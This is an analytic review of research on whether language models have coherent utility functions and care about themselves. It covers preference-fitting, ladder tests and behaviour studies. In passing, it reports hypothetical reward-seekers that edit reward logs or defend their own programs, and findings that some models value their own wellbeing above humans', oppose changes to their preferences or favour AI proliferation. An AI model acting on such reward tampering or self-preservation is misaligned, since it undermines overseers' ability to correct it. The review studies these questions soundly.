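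"Reward" can also refer to several things. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an AI that wants a high number in the log files that record its rewards. It could get this by editing the files, even if the edit didn't change the reward used in training. They also describe a "wireheader", which wants certain patterns of activity inside itself that training has linked to success. They compare the role of these patterns to the role of happiness in people, and say that the wireheader would choose to enter an experience machine. This is much closer to the hedonist's picture of human motives. But it would be a desire for the system's own welfare only if the system had a welfare and the patterns were part of it, for example because they were pleasant.

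A reward-seeker may nonetheless behave as if it cared about itself. Ring and Orseau consider an agent with a delusion box in an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. While its program is intact, the agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step. If the environment replaces that program with a simpler one, the rewards stop. In this setup, the reward-seeker's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

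Someone watching a system defend its program could not tell whether it wanted reward or survival without offering it a choice between them. The developers' offer of a high reward for harmful behaviour comes close to such a choice, because a reward-seeker would accept it even if it expected the developers to respond by changing what it wanted.

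## Do language models' choices fit one utility function?

Researchers can test whether a language model's choices fit a utility function without knowing whether the model wants reward or anything else. They ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether one ranking accounts for its answers. If one does, the ranking claim is true of the model, at least for those outcomes, but the single-aim and own-welfare claims need other evidence.

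### Twenty-three models and 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on about 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The researchers presented two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, so the result for each pair was the percentage of times the model chose one outcome over the other.

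They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The variances allow for some inconsistency, so the test is how well the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting. This test has content, unlike a utility function that somebody constructs afterwards to match whatever an agent did.

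The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Larger models were also more decisive, more often choosing the same outcome whichever order the options came in. Cyclical preferences became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. (A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of them.)

Larger models' utilities for lotteries also came closer to the average utility of the prizes. In another test, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the function still fails to predict many of the answers.

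### How the models ranked themselves

Some of the outcomes concerned the models' own wellbeing. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different amounts of wellbeing for various people and AI systems, measured in years of healthy life, and fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each. The curves imply exchange rates between them. For example, if two curves both have a = 1 but the first has a b that is 0.69 higher, one year for the first party is worth two years for the second, because ln 2 is about 0.69.

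On this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which the researchers call "a degree of selfishness". It also valued other AI systems' wellbeing above the wellbeing of some humans.

A model whose choices placed no value on itself could fit one function just as well, so this result doesn't follow from the fit. On rising curves of this shape, enough healthy years for the American will outweigh any fixed amount of the model's own wellbeing, so the result isn't egoism either. It is also unclear how a model interprets "you" in these questions. Other outcomes on the list included receiving a horse and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, so the model may have answered as a person would.

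Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed, and that some models favoured outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied. A model could have either preference without being concerned for its own good. The machine that wanted only a larger forest would have both, because keeping its preferences and having more machines like it would help the forest grow.

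In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested more directly whether models weigh consequences for themselves. They told each model to pick 1, 2 or 3, which would earn it that many points, and to get as many points as possible. Picking 3 would also bring something unwelcome, such as shutdown or deletion, at a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 would earn the model free time. A model that cared about these things should give up the extra point once the stakes were high enough. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only 5 showed what the researchers count as meaningful coherence.

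A model that always picks 3 is still choosing consistently. It may care only about the points, as the prompt told it to, or it may not believe the threat. The result is better evidence against a strong concern for self-preservation than against a utility function.

Models' answers about their own gains may also be a poor guide to what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to models' answers with the models' choices in the final round of several games, when they have no later moves to plan for. The fitted preferences covered the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Preferences and choices differed most consistently on the model's own payoff.

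### A hundred ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 outcomes from the same list, which has 510 by their count, and built a seven-step "ladder" around each. The original outcome is the fourth step, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. They compared every step with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each, and swapped the order of the options half the time.

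Suppose a ladder describes a flat in New York in seven steps, from damp and dark to magnificent, and the alternative is a national carbon tax. As the flat improves, a coherent chooser may keep preferring the tax or switch to the flat, but the flat's win rate should never fall. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass this test, but the curve would fail if the fifth figure were 48%, because that is below the 50% at the fourth step.

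This is a harder test than fitting utilities to fixed choices because the researchers decide in advance what order the utilities must follow. With a fixed list, the fitted function can put a carbon tax and a flat in whichever order the model favours. The ladders also require a model to distinguish between close options. Three outcomes drawn at random from the original list will often be far apart in value, like a kayak and an asteroid strike, and even a fairly erratic chooser will seldom rank those in a circle.

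Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The highest rate was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. When the models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the one the researchers had ranked higher about 97% of the time. So a model might prefer the fifth flat to the fourth, the fourth flat to the tax, and the tax to the fifth flat.

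The researchers tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and on. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant trend across the steps:

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
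| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size, but the largest model did worse than Mini both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% without reasoning. But the pass rate of GLM-4.5, an open-weight Chinese model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

#### Is the criterion too strict?

A curve passes only if all six successive comparisons are correct. If each were correct 92% of the time, independently of the others, only about 61% of curves would pass. The average score is therefore compatible with a chooser that makes occasional small mistakes.

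Ajayi and colleagues report less strict measures for this reason. One measures how well the observed win rates fit a curve that only rises or only falls. The average R² was 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit. Because this measure also accepts falling curves, a version of GLM-4.5 with only its initial training scored 0.964, although only 10.1% of its curves passed the strict test. Averaged over all configurations, 77.2% of curves had a significant trend.

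The researchers also used the step number and the identity of the alternative to predict choices they had held back. For pairs of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome in only one, the predicted probability of that choice was higher for that trial 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the step numbers. So the models respond to improvements, though not reliably from one step to the next.

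Some failures may also be due to flaws in the ladders. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 candidate ladders, 9 passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones that passed two other checks. They acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

The strict criterion can also be too lenient, because a curve with no trend passes. A model that prefers every version of the flat to the tax can pass without distinguishing the better versions from the worse ones. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but also the lowest share of curves with a significant trend, at 58.0%. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the pass rate and reduced the share of curves with a trend. Part of the gain may therefore come from models firmly preferring one option, which leaves less room for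 a dip, rather than from finer judgement about the steps.

### Order, wording and neutral answers

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of questions to answer or jobs to do, and each model then had to start on the one it chose. For the questions, cycles were less common in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. This agrees with *Utility Engineering* and not with the ladder experiment, but some of the trend came from weaker models that tended to choose options by their position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions, while for jobs it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

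Researchers disagree about what position bias means. Mazeika and colleagues think models use it to express indifference when a prompt doesn't allow a tie. For example, when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Counting such answers as ties also improved the fit of the utility functions for many models. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause, including position bias.

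The first view seems right about the car, but the example doesn't establish indifference, because a model with incomplete preferences might behave the same way. Based on the small-improvement argument, a better test would be to raise the $3,000 by $50 and see whether the model then always takes the money.

Forced choices can hide ties and make weak preferences look strong. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeats the comparison between countries using rating scales. A hierarchy of countries appeared on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but adding a neutral midpoint made the scores more uniform. The forced choice may have created the hierarchy, or models may have learned to give the respectable, neutral answer when it is available.

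The correlation between a model's stated general values and its choices in particular situations also depends partly on whether the questionnaire allows neutral answers. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the correlation rose when models could be neutral about general values but still had to choose in the particular situations. When they could also be neutral in the situations, many repeatedly answered that it depended or that the options were equal, and the correlation fell to about zero or below.

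GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors or relabelled the options. Changing how the options are framed can have a larger effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), an evaluation of Google's Gemma 4, found that framing moved the model's choices about four times as much as presentation order did.

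### What a good fit shows about motives

A utility function that fits a model's answers very well may describe a role the model is playing rather than its own desires. Mazeika and colleagues asked a language model to answer their questions as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. These results don't show that the model wants what Sanders wants and what Trump wants. Its answers in its usual role as an assistant may express its own desires, but a consistent ranking isn't enough to show that they do.

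One test is whether a model's ranking affects anything else it does. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. The rankings predicted the models' donation advice, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

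But the rankings had little effect on how well the models worked. When a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly earn money for one of the entities, two models did slightly better for those they preferred, one leaned the other way and two showed no clear difference. In one of the two that did better, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The rankings had no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools, though the experiment was too small to detect a slight one. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned in training, not the pursuit of goals.

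Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a stronger test. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

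The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because entries written after an explicit instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of the time against those written without one. The models also responded to what a prize would fund. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

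This result counts heavily against treating the fitted utilities as motives. If a woman says she would much rather cure her brother than clean up a stream, we expect her to work harder for a prize that pays for the cure. The result also makes the rankings of nationalities less alarming. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that the models again rated some nationalities and religions far above others, but these ratings had no detectable effect on their work. But the models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and training to be helpful may override preferences that would matter in other settings.

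Some preferences do guide which tasks models choose. Wang and colleagues found that models chose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of writing models produce when told to do whatever they like. A habit of writing contemplative essays could explain both the free writing and the choice of questions, so the label "leisure" does not necessarily mean that models enjoy them.

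A poor fit would be just as hard to interpret. A model that fails the ladder test could still be self-interested, because a weak-willed egoist can be inconsistent. It could also still have a single aim. For example, a model whose only terminal desire was its grader's approval might believe that graders reward different answers to slightly different questions. Its ranking of flats and carbon taxes could then be circular.
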